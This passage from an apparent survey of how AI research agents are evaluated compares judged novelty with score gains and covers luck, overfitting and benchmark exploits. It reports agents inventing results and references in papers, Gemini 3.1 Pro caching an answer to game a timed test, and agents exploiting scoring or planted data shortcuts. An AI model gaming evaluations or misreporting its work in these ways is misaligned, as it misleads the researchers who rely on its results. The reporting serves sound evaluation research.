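Differences between tasks could also produce the correlation. On TIGER, a system that predicts a shopper's next purchase, one agent improved on the baseline by 98%, while on WuKong, which predicts clicks, no agent gained more than 2.4%. If agents make bigger changes where the baseline leaves more room for improvement, novelty and gains will rise together across tasks even if novelty does nothing to improve results. This can be checked against the published figures for one agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code.

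| Task | Novelty rating | Improvement over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 3.00 | 43.4% |
| HSTU | 2.67 | 26.0% |
| WuKong | 2.56 | 1.7% |
| IntSR | 2.11 | −4.8% |
| RankMixer | 2.11 | 1.5% |
| OneTrans | 2.00 | 10.3% |

These six points have a correlation of about 0.81, even though every row uses the same model and scaffold. Differences between tasks could therefore account for most of the 0.79 correlation, which doesn't show that the more novel of two solutions to the same task will do better.

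The library experiment does compare solutions to the same task. Novelty ratings and scores both rose on all six tasks, but the increase in novelty did not reliably predict the size of the score gain. The novelty rating rose by 0.89 on both IntSR and RankMixer, while the score rose by 14.6% on IntSR and 0.25% on RankMixer. Tian and colleagues' explanation is that an idea helps when it addresses a real weakness of the baseline, and that changing other components can raise novelty while adding little to the score.

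### Measuring gain and distance separately

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, give each solution two scores instead of one:

gain = the solution's score − the best known score

novelty = the distance to the most similar known solution, from 0 to 100

To measure the distance, OpenAI's coding agent Codex summarises each solution in words and pseudocode. GPT-5 then compares two summaries on six aspects of the method, from 0 (essentially the same) to 4 (a completely different approach). If the six scores are 3, 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2, they total 13 out of 24, so the distance is 54. A solution that breaks the task's rules gets a novelty of 0.

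Scoring novelty and effectiveness separately distinguishes outcomes that a single rating would mix up. A large gain is a breakthrough if the solution is very different from existing ones, and a refinement if it is similar to them. A very different solution that only matches the record is still a new way of solving the problem, but one that scores far below the record is a failed experiment.

The researchers tested three scaffolds with DeepSeek-V3.1, now an old model, on ten tasks, mostly from conference competitions. They kept the best of three trials of up to 12 hours each. No agent beat the best known solution on any task. No agent produced a valid solution for meta-learning or action localisation, two problems that also appear in MLRC-Bench.

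Across the 18 valid results, the rank correlation between novelty and relative gain was about −0.03. The solution with the highest novelty, 83, classified microscope images of cells and scored 0.09, against a record of 99.76. The solution that came closest to a record had a novelty of only 25. It packed circles into a square, and the sum of their radii was within 0.008 of the best known total, 2.635.

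That figure has the same weaknesses as the one from MLRC-Bench, since it mixes tasks and comes from agents that mostly did badly. Depending on the scaffold, valid solutions were on average 45% to 69% below the record. Score differences among solutions that bad may reflect bugs more than ideas.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also asked one scaffold, AIDE, for innovative solutions on three tasks, and its performance scores fell on all three. On circle packing, novelty rose from 35 to 58 while the total radius shrank by 0.12. On another task, novelty fell from 71 to 50, although the paper reports that the request raised novelty. Asking for novelty therefore seems to have lowered performance without reliably increasing novelty, though three tasks are too few to be sure.

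The distance measure did well in small checks. In 50 comparisons, programs with only superficial changes, such as renamed variables, had an average distance of 1.0 from the original, while programs that used a different algorithm or implementation averaged 9.8. GPT-5 and human programmers agreed on which program was more different in six of eight cases. The measure's main weakness is that each of the ten tasks has only two to five known solutions to compare against, so a method can be far from all of them and still be common elsewhere.

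### Ideas before and after people carried them out

Even experts find it hard to tell from a description whether an idea will work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them, and judged the model's ideas more novel.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then tested such ideas by randomly assigning one to each of 43 researchers to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

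| Rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

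Si and colleagues read the reviews to find out why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated it accordingly. Afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the model's ideas had also called for human raters, an attractive feature that the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. But even without those six, ratings of the model's ideas still fell significantly more.

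Ratings from before the experiments were mostly weak predictors of ratings afterwards. For the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

The average novelty rating of the model's ideas fell by a full point, although the methods had not changed. The first reviewers may have partly rated how promising the ideas seemed, not just how new they were. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, but this was also true for the human ideas, whose novelty rating stayed the same.

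The ideas were all about prompting techniques for language models, and much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The drop might be smaller for a current model or a different kind of research.

These results also limit what a judge's agreement with experts can show. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that model judges agreed with expert reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with one another. The best judges now agree with experts about as much as experts agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 research ideas, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on for both the experts and the models.

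But these experts rated descriptions, and Si and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings predict a project's outcome poorly. A judge could match the experts perfectly and make all the same mistakes. It could also rate more consistently than they do while relying on irrelevant features of the text, a risk that Si, Yang and Hashimoto pointed out in 2024.

### Grading whole papers

A finished paper gives a judge more information than an idea does because it includes results. But a judge that sees only the paper cannot verify that those results are real.

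Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, examined what such a judge misses. An earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench (2025), has 201 open-ended tasks from conference workshops and evaluates the stages of a project separately as well as the whole. In the new study, a single agent carried out each project, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 and Kimi Code running K2.5 each wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science.

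The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic reviewer, scored the papers without seeing anything else. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and experiment logs. Finally, two of the researchers checked each paper and its files by hand.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
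| Papers that did not match their code or logs | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from the planned experiments | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's average score, based on the papers alone, fell between the averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human submissions to ICLR, a leading conference. But after checking the files, the researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for such a conference. Some of Kimi Code's papers contained invented results or comparisons with baselines that the agent had never run. Claude Code occasionally made up results when its experiments failed.

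The automatic reviewer was not much better at judging human-written papers. Human reviewers had scored ICLR's accepted papers 1.52 points higher than its rejected ones, but the automatic reviewer's scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25 points. It doesn't give an accept-or-reject decision, so the researchers inferred one from the text of each review. Based on those inferred decisions, it would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected.

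When reviewers could see the code, Claude Code's lead over Codex also shrank, from 0.52 points to 0.09. Different reviewers gave the two sets of scores, so the change may not be due only to seeing the code. The researchers' own checks are firmer evidence because they can be settled objectively, by comparing the numbers in a paper with the logs. The researchers deliberately left novelty out of these checks because it is more subjective.

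Reviewers with access to the code rated Claude Code's papers highest for novelty and Codex's highest for reproducibility and integrity of results. Ranking the agents on novelty alone would therefore have favored Claude Code, whose papers failed to match their own files six times as often as Codex's.

### Uses for judges and ways to check them

Language models are better suited to describing solutions than to predicting their value. They can sort thousands of code changes by type, find the earlier solutions that most resemble a new one, or point out where a paper's claims don't match its logs. The answers are in the material the model has read, and people can check a sample of them.

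Using a model judge to choose which ideas to try first is riskier. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with advanced training compared pairs of AI-generated research reports. A model judge agreed with 68% of their choices, against 50% for guessing. The study covered only ten pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. A judge that is somewhat better than chance can still save money if it only decides the order of experiments. It does more harm if it discards ideas permanently, especially when it favours ones that merely sound impressive.

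Several precautions make a judge's ratings of novelty more reliable. Tian and colleagues give their judges the difference between the original and final code, along with the command that produced the final result. The judges must ignore abandoned code and cite specific changes to justify a rating of 3 or 4, and they can leave a case unresolved. Tian and colleagues withhold the test scores, which could bias the judges toward rating a solution as novel because it succeeded.

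A judge also needs earlier solutions to compare with, and researchers should test it for bias. Bhushan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did not favour longer plans or code. They also checked whether it favoured its own work by comparing its ratings with those of DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 rated its own solutions 0.13 points higher than DeepSeek did, and Qwen's 0.30 points higher, so it was, if anything, stricter with its own work.

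Bhushan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between GPT-5's and people's judgments of how novel a solution is relative to an agent's own earlier attempts. This doesn't establish that GPT-5 is equally good at comparing agents' solutions with thousands of human notebooks, the method they used to find that GPT-5's solutions were more novel than those of medal-winning people.

A better test of whether judged novelty predicts gains would have the judge rate many ideas for the same task before anyone tried them. One capable agent would then implement them all with the same budget for each. The task would need enough room for improvement that the gain from a good idea could exceed the noise.

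## Which kinds of research problem agents handle well or badly

The same agent can make progress on one research problem and none on another. On MLRC-Bench, GPT-4o closed 47.5% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry on rainfall prediction, but did worse than the baseline on unlearning and meta-learning. Zhang and colleagues think solutions available online helped on rainfall prediction, including variants of U-Net, a neural network that turns one image into another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 39.9% of the gap on recovering backdoor triggers, but the baseline there was so weak that most sensible methods would have beaten it.

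No model beat the baseline on meta-learning in any trial. Four of the five models had the same best score, −4.9, which suggests that they submitted nearly identical code, perhaps the baseline with no effective change. Claude's −94.7 on unlearning is due more to its two-step method than to the task being impossible, since three other models made small gains on it.

Stronger models also perform unevenly across tasks. Yang and colleagues compared human designs with those of six agents running models from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The table gives the agents' results on each task, with and without the human papers and code.

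| Task | Measure | Human record | Best agent | Results that matched or beat the record | Human entries collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in text | F1 score | 0.552 | 0.564 | 8 of 12 | 24 |
| Bird species | Accuracy | 0.931 | 0.936 | 1 of 12 | 44 |
| Weather | Error (lower is better) | 0.217 | 0.207 | 1 of 12 | 75 |
| Subjects of papers in a citation network | Accuracy | 0.780 | 0.771 | 0 of 12 | 81 |
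| Links between proteins | Share of true links ranked highly | 0.766 | 0.649 | 0 of 12 | 27 |
| Temperature of a power transformer (ETTh1) | Error (lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.505 | 0 of 12 | 76 |

Agents usually beat the record on emotions, but on ETTh1 even the best agent's error was 34.7% higher than the human one.

Four factors could explain these differences. Agents may do well when a recipe for the task is already public, when the baseline is weak, or when they get fast and reliable feedback. They may do badly when people have already refined the best solution so much that there is little room for improvement.

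### Public recipes

Agents can do very badly at outlining organs and tumours in medical scans, even though the standard tool for this, nnU-Net, is free software that automatically adapts a U-Net to a new dataset. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) found that agents often overlooked it. The study tested three scaffolds (AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent), all running GPT-5, on 20 challenges from ten medical imaging contests, with 24 hours per challenge on H100 GPUs.

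The best agent scored 0.04 at outlining brain tissue damaged by a stroke, compared with a human reference of 0.79. The score measures overlap with experts' outlines, and 1 is perfect. No agent scored above 0 at outlining tissue in microscope slides. Averaged over all 20 challenges, the three scaffolds ranked between the 5th and the 12th percentile. These percentiles compare agents with at most the ten best human entries in each contest, so an agent at the 0th percentile could still have beaten many other entrants. That is unlikely where overlap scores were near zero.

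Kenia and colleagues also tested whether the agents fell short only because they didn't know the winning methods. For ten medical contests from MLE-bench, they gave the agents the winning teams' reports, which described the methods but didn't include the full code. Of the 30 combinations of scaffold and contest, nine improved with the report, 16 got worse and five stayed the same. None of the 30 reached the human reference score.

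On medical problems, the agents struggled to handle three-dimensional scans, unfamiliar file formats and images too large to process whole. A written method doesn't help an agent that can't implement it. The agents also typically used only 10% to 20% of the GPU's memory. The medical subject matter was not itself the obstacle, since ML-Master beat the human reference without help on a standard image-classification contest, detecting cancer in small microscope images.

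The choice of model mattered more than the percentiles show. When Kenia and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet in ML-Master, its overlap score on stroke damage rose from 0.00 to 0.65. The solution went from useless to working, but still reached only the 25th percentile. All these models are from 2025, so current ones might do much better on these contests.

*InnovatorBench* more directly separates knowing a method from applying it. Its 20 tasks come from published papers on language models. The baseline scores about 0 and the source paper's solution about 80. Claude Sonnet 4, another model from 2025, attempted every task with and without a hint describing the solution.

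| Type of task | Number of tasks | Score without hint | Score with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting or creating a training dataset | 4 | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Filtering a dataset | 3 | 30.9 | 16.9 |
| Enriching a dataset | 5 | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Designing a loss | 3 | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Designing a reward for reinforcement learning | 2 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Building a scaffold around a finished model | 3 | 36.6 | 21.0 |

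The hints helped on tasks about losses and rewards. In one of these tasks, the agent had to keep a language model from becoming so certain of its answers early in reinforcement learning that it stopped exploring alternatives. A hint to loosen the limit on how far a training step can raise a token's probability increased the agent's score from 4.5 to 29.4.

On the data tasks, the hints lowered the average scores. *InnovatorBench* attributes this to the agent copying the suggested method rigidly and making coding mistakes, whereas without a hint it chose a simpler method that worked. That is plausible, but the averages depend on very few tasks. The whole drop in filtering comes from one task, where the score fell from 81.4 to 29.5, while the other two filtering scores rose.

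Giving agents prepared papers and code had similarly mixed effects in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Five of the six agents did better with them on the citation network, by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points, but four did worse on ETTh1. The agents opened very few of the files, so this is a weak test of how much the papers and code could have helped.

A public recipe therefore seems to help when the agent can carry it out, as with U-Net for rainfall. Public availability doesn't explain why agents can carry out some recipes and not others.

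### Weak baselines

The backdoor result fits the idea that agents do well against weak baselines, but a large gap between the baseline and the top human solution doesn't predict success on MLRC-Bench. In percentage terms, the gap was larger on meta-learning and product recommendation than on rainfall, yet agents made almost no progress on those two tasks.

A baseline can score badly because it uses a poor method that is easy to replace, or because the problem is hard and only the best human teams solved it. The gap between the baseline and the best teams can be the same size in both cases, but an agent has a much better chance of closing it in the first.

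*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its five problems come from combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best arrangement among a vast number of possibilities, rather than machine learning. The study is still useful here because its agents tackled the same problems both by improving a solver (a problem-solving program) that people had written and by writing their own from scratch. The agents ran Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and GPT-6 Astra also helped improve two of the solvers.

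The table gives average results on problems the agents had not seen during development. Lower is better throughout.

| Problem | Measure | Human solver | Agents improving it | Agents starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs on a line of machines | Time above the best known | 2.05% | 0.45% to 1.08% | −0.46% to −0.22% |
| Shortest route through many cities | Length above the best known | 2.24% | 0.014% to 0.073% | 0.40% to 2.20% |
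| Cutting glass | Wasted glass | 5.34% | 5.19% to 5.32% | 18.7% to 27.4% |
| Planning power-grid maintenance | Risk score | 17,166 | 16,959 to 16,987 | 16,696 to 17,888 |
| Loading trucks | Cost above the best contest entry | 0.42% | −0.29% to 0.27% | 21.7% to 63.4% |

The figures for grid maintenance and truck loading cover only the problems that every solver completed reliably, which were 6 of 15 and 83 of 105 respectively.

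On the route problem, the agents greatly improved on the human solver's results, but none did better than the same solver with one setting changed. The solver, EAX, keeps a population of routes and makes new ones by combining parts of two old ones. Its routes were 2.24% longer than the best known, and the four agents cut this excess to between 0.014% and 0.073%. Lv and colleagues got 0.014% just by reducing EAX's population from 300 routes to 100. All four agents had kept EAX's central method of combining routes and changed the parts around it, including the population size.

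All four agents beat the adjusted version of EAX on the smaller route problems used during development, but they lost that advantage on larger ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best average of the four in development and the worst in the final test, mainly because of its results on the two problems with the most cities.

Agents do better on scheduling. The supplied solver repeatedly removes some jobs from a schedule and puts them back in better places. The agents went beyond tuning this algorithm and changed how it chose jobs to remove, how it searched for improvements and when it accepted a worse schedule. The solvers that agents wrote from scratch did better still, and their schedules were on average shorter than the best known ones in the benchmark.

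As with EAX, a better human baseline might still have made the agents' lead much smaller. The supplied scheduling solver was well short of the best known results, and Lv and colleagues didn't test every strong solver available. But a weak baseline can't explain how the agents' own solvers beat the best known schedules, which don't depend on the supplied solver.

### Fast and reliable feedback

An agent learns which changes help by running experiments, so it should do better when results come quickly and depend little on chance. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for this by measuring where agents had trouble in different kinds of task. They used each agent's record to calculate three scores between 0 and 1. The framing score is high if the agent finds a strong solution early. The execution score is high if its changes run and give correct results. The feedback score is high if it keeps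 its best solution and recovers quickly when a change makes things worse.

In model development, the execution score was 0.985, the highest of any task family, but the feedback score was 0.743, the lowest. The agents' code almost always ran, but they often failed to keep the improvements they had made. Noise may be part of the reason, since an agent can build on a change that scored well only by chance.

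Agents had little trouble with puzzles at any stage, scoring 0.737 on framing and about 0.93 on the other two. The gap between the best and worst models was also smallest on puzzles.

GPU programming doesn't fit the feedback explanation. An agent can usually time a GPU program in seconds and check its output exactly, so feedback should be excellent. But agents had trouble finding improvements and getting them to work, and this family had the lowest framing score (0.370) and the lowest execution score (0.850). Once agents found an improvement, they usually kept it, with a feedback score of 0.924.

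Li and colleagues calculate the framing score from test results, so a low score doesn't prove that the agent's ideas were bad. The reference solutions may be harder to come close to in GPU programming. There were also only four GPU programming tasks.

According to *InnovatorBench*, feedback also matters because a small mistake can do a lot of damage. A model trained on a dataset with some poor examples is still usable, but a slightly wrong loss or reward can make training collapse. The four models that scored above zero all did better on the data tasks than on the loss and reward tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged 25.7 on the 12 data tasks and 12.4 on the five loss and reward tasks.

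This difference depends mostly on two data tasks, on which Claude scored 81.4 and 86.3. They account for more than half of its total on data, and without them its average falls to 14.1, barely above its result on losses and rewards. Scores also varied widely within each type of task. Of the five tasks about enriching a dataset, Claude scored 86.3 on one, 27.3 on another and zero on the other three.

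Slow feedback caused more visible problems. In one trial, an agent with 21 hours left stopped a training run that needed about ten so it could look for something faster. GPT-5 began repeating actions rapidly once training started, which ended its trials early. It scored close to zero on every loss and reward task.

GPT-5 scored 92.5 and 87.8 on two of the three scaffold tasks, higher than the papers' own solutions. Neither task required training. The agent had to write a program that used an already trained model to solve visual problems, such as questions about geometry. Its programs restated the allowed answers, retried failed requests and enforced a strict output format. This was careful engineering that the agent could check within minutes. But GPT-5 scored 0 on the third task, building a web research assistant, which also required no training.

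Rainfall is the clearest exception to the feedback explanation. Its baseline was slow to train, but four of the five models got their highest score on it. Meta-learning was also slow, and the agents achieved nothing on it. A familiar method may make up for slow feedback because the agent needs fewer experiments to find something that works.

### Highly refined human solutions

The route-planning, glass-cutting and truck-loading problems in Lv and colleagues' study fit the idea that agents fail where people have already refined their solutions. On all three, the agents' own solvers were far behind those that experts had developed over years of research or a long contest. Every truck-loading plan from the agents' own solvers followed the rules, which cover stacking, delivery order and axle weight, but the plans cost much more than those from the human solvers.

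When the agents started with the human code, they could improve even refined solutions. The glass-cutting solver came from the champions of a 2018 contest, and Kimi K3 reduced its waste from 5.34% to 5.19%. It improved the average result on 13 of the 15 test problems and matched it on the other two. On truck loading, Kimi K3 improved a solver that had placed sixth in its contest until its plans were on average 0.29% cheaper than those of the best contest entries.

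These gains are small in absolute terms, as expected when there is little room for improvement. Gap closure can't measure them, because the agent starts from the human solution. An agent that slightly improves a champion's solver may be more useful than one that closes half the gap from a poor baseline.

Agents' performance in Yang and colleagues' results doesn't follow any obvious measure of how much work people had already put into a task. One rough measure is the number of human entries. Agents did best on the emotions task, which had the fewest entries, but did badly on the task about links between proteins, which had only three more. The age of the human record doesn't explain the differences either. The records for emotions and ETTh1 both date from 2026, but agents usually beat the emotions record and never came near the ETTh1 record.

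### Cases that fit none of the explanations

The four explanations don't easily explain why agents did better on the weather task than on ETTh1. Both tasks involve forecasting a series of measurements, use the same measure of error and have about 75 human entries, and the agents worked under the same limits on both. But one agent beat the human weather record by 4.6%, while the best ETTh1 result was more than a third worse than the human record. Ten of the 12 ETTh1 results had errors between 0.50 and 0.55, as if the same obstacle had held the agents back.

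The winning weather method differed from the nearest human method in three modules, while the best agent methods on the other five tasks differed in at most one. Moving away from human designs may have helped, but one success isn't enough to show that.

The best agent fell 15% short of the record on the protein task, which is also puzzling because few human methods existed, their papers were available, and the agents got the same kind of feedback as on the emotions task. The protein network is very large, so the single older GPU may have limited the agents, but the study didn't test this.

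On MLRC-Bench, no model closed more than 3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human solution in product recommendation or in finding actions in videos. Agents should have done reasonably well on both, because the problems have a long published literature, the baselines were far below the top human solutions, and no run could last longer than half an hour. The winning solutions may have been unusually refined, but the agents made too little progress for that to matter.

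A fifth factor, the code an agent starts with, explains some of the results that the other four do not. MLRC-Bench agents had a working baseline to modify, while Kenia and colleagues' agents had to build a complete system from raw scans. Among the medical challenges, agents came closest to the human reference on rating CT image quality, where R&D-Agent scored 2.66 and the reference scored 2.74. This was also the only medical challenge that required a simple table of answers instead of separate prediction files. Two extra days raised R&D-Agent's score on it to 2.70 but did little to improve results on the harder challenges.

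Starting code doesn't always help agents. In Lv and colleagues' study, agents did far better on routes, glass cutting and truck loading when they started with the human solver, but worse on scheduling. On grid maintenance, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash reduced the risk score by about 1% when they improved the human solver and by about 2.5% when they wrote their own, while GLM-5.3 did better with the human code. Agents seem to benefit from starting code that is better than they could write themselves, but they may get stuck with a poor design if the code is mediocre. The scheduling comparison is less certain because the agents' development budgets may have differed between the two conditions.

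The researchers didn't choose these tasks to separate the possible causes, which often occur together. A problem that people have studied for years tends to have both public recipes, which should raise an agent's score, and a refined best solution, which should lower it. There are only a few tasks of each kind, and every study uses different models and time limits, so almost any explanation fits some of the results.

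Separating the causes would require changing one condition at a time on the same task. The hints in *InnovatorBench* and the two starting points in Lv and colleagues' study come closest to this. A fuller test could run the same agent on one contest with a weak and a strong baseline, with and without the winner's method, and with quick and slow access to scores. It would need many trials in each condition, because results often vary between runs by as much as the effects being measured.

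## Scores that rise without a better method

An agent can raise its score without improving its method. It can get lucky, fit its solution to the quirks of the development data, or exploit a weakness in the scoring. All three inflate gap closure and can make a useless idea look like a new method that works.

### Luck and repeated runs

Two training runs of the same code rarely get the same score, because training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the top human solution scores 5 points above the baseline. The best of eight draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that runs the same code eight times and reports the best result gains on average 1.42 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7 points, or 14% of the gap between the baseline and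 the top human solution, without changing the code.

| Identical runs | Expected lead of the best run over the mean | Share of a 5-point gap | Share of a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 points | 6% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.51 points | 10% | 26% |
| 8 | 0.71 points | 14% | 36% |
| 100 | 1.25 points | 25% | 63% |

For comparison, the best model on MLRC-Bench closed 9.3% of the gap on average, also using the best of eight trials. The noise on those tasks may have been smaller than in this example, but a result of that size needs repeated runs before anyone can attribute it to the method.

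Luck can also produce false claims of novelty. If an agent tries eight useless changes, the best will score about 0.7 points above their average by chance, and the agent may credit the idea behind it for the gain. The InnovationEval agents gave themselves more chances at a lucky score by repeating nearly identical training runs.

Choosing a run on development data and scoring it once on test data removes the bias if chance affects the two scores independently. For example, if all eight models are equally good and their development scores differ only because each happens to suit different examples, the chosen model's expected test score is the mean for all eight.

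But training the same code twice can also produce one model that is better than the other. Choosing on development data then tends to pick a better model. The test score is a fair measure of that model but overstates the method, because anyone who reruns the method should expect an average result. If development and test scores vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.5, half of the 0.7 points remains in the test score, which is still 7% of the gap. The precaution also fails if the two datasets overlap, or if someone scores several trials on the test data and reports the highest.

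Reporting the best run also makes unreliable agents look better. On the 36 AutoLab tasks, Li and colleagues found that the strongest and weakest of seven models were 0.237 apart on the average of three runs but only 0.122 apart on the best of three. Luck is only part of the reason the gap narrows, since an agent can develop a different solution in each run.

A lucky score does more damage when an agent builds on it. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's code and keeps the changes that raise its grade. They warn that one noisy comparison can make a false improvement the starting point for all later changes.

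### Fitting the development data

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much fitting the development data lowers agents' results on 22 Kaggle contests from MLE-bench. The agents, most of which ran DeepSeek R1, worked for 24 hours and submitted the solution with the best development score. When the researchers instead picked the solution with the best test score from the same search, the share of attempts that won a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, because the agents had often found a medal-winning solution but submitted a different one.

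With the AIDE scaffold, development scores kept improving throughout the 24 hours, while test scores levelled off and then fell slightly. When Toledo and colleagues extended the search to 90 hours, the medal rate of one of their own agents reached about 53% and then fell.

The figure of 9 to 13 points probably overstates the harm, because picking the highest of many test scores also benefits from luck. Toledo and colleagues tested a remedy that benefits from luck in the same way. They took the three solutions with the best development scores and counted whichever did best on the test, which raised the medal rate by about 10 points.

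In their later work on AIRA_2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues blamed unreliable measurement more than memorised data. In the earlier setup, each agent wrote its own evaluation code and could split the data differently for every solution, so a poor solution could win because of an easy split or a bug. They found bugs that produced perfect development scores on any split, and no later solution could beat those scores.

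AIRA_2 split the available data once and used the same split for every solution. The agent trained on 80% of the data, the scaffold used 10% to guide the search, and the last 10% served only to choose the final solution. Scoring ran outside the agent's workspace, with the answers hidden from the agent.

On 30 Kaggle contests, AIRA_2 reached an average percentile rank of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. Without the new evaluation procedure, it reached 56.8 and then 56.3, so the extra two days did not improve its rank. (The paper's text reports a slightly smaller benefit from the procedure than these figures imply, 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72.) With the procedure, choosing the final solution by its test score would have added only about 4 points.

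Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tried choosing the final solution using the same data that had guided the search. This worked almost as well as using the unseen 10%, which would be surprising if the agent had heavily overfitted the search data. Their explanation is convincing for this scaffold. But they removed the fixed split, the hidden answers and the outside scoring together, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

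Other agents also overfit very little when they received limited information about the development data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, let Claude agents submit up to 50 models per task and told them only whether each model beat the previous best. On five classification tasks, accuracy on the development data and on held-out data differed by at most 1.9 percentage points. These agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw exact scores.

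There is a mathematical reason to expect small differences here. The final model can depend on the development data only through the sequence of yes-or-no answers. If there are *N* possible sequences and *n* development examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's accuracy on those examples differs from its true accuracy by no more than

√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Bertran and colleagues stopped the search after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which gives about 14 million possible sequences. With 5,000 examples and a 5% risk of error shared equally among the seven improvements, the difference is at most 4.7 percentage points. This limit depends on the logarithm of the number of possible sequences, so even millions of them allow only limited overfitting.

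The differences were much larger when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the development examples, told them to maximise the score by any means, and made some tasks easier to overfit, for example by using smaller development sets. Agents often trained on the examples meant for checking. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new record, the development result was more than 10% better than the held-out one.

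*FML-bench* subtracts an agent's normalised improvement on test data from its improvement on development data, and interprets a positive result as overfitting. But harder test data can also produce a positive result, and Bespoke Labs warns in *AutoResearchExam*, a set of 29 tasks from September 2026, that the difference alone doesn't prove overfitting.

In AutoResearchExam, agents work for 24 hours and can submit as often as they like. After each submission they see a development score, but they never see a test score. Models that submitted more often did no better on the hidden tests (correlation −0.26). GPT-5.6 Sol submitted very often, and it only tuned settings in 55.5% of its sampled rounds, compared with 7.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. The real difference in tuning may be smaller, because a language model classified the rounds and Fable 5.1 sometimes compared several variants privately before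 submitting one.

### Evaluation exploits

Li and colleagues analyzed 252 solutions and found 16 that exploited the test and 3 that used a new method. GPT-5.5 produced eight of the 16 exploits. When these agents departed from standard techniques, they more often exploited the test than found a new method.

The count of 16 is approximate because the researchers' manual review did not cover the exploits. Exploits often score highly, so they may be more common among these best-of-three solutions than among all the runs.

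In another experiment, Li and colleagues had agents write down lessons from one task and use them on others. One lesson that Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded amounted to a way around the test. On a later task, which was to speed up a standard calculation, the agent stored the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.620 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster.

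A measure of distance from human work may also rate exploits as highly novel, because they don't resemble honest human solutions. Combined with a high score, that rating would make an exploit look like a breakthrough. To guard against this, InnoGym assigns a novelty score of 0 to solutions that break the rules.

Some shortcuts are in the data rather than in the scoring code. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted such shortcuts in three prediction tasks. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can learn how the features relate to the value it must predict, or it can look up the average value for each entity. Looking up averages gives a better public score but fails on the hidden test, where all the entities are new.

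Language-model judges found that agents had taken such shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and in 82.5% of runs on the entity task. Warning agents against them lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the seven agents usually showed in their records that they had recognised the problem. The paper calls this "cheating", which may be too strong a word for some runs. Looking up a known user's history is reasonable if the same users will return, and in half of the runs agents were not warned against it.

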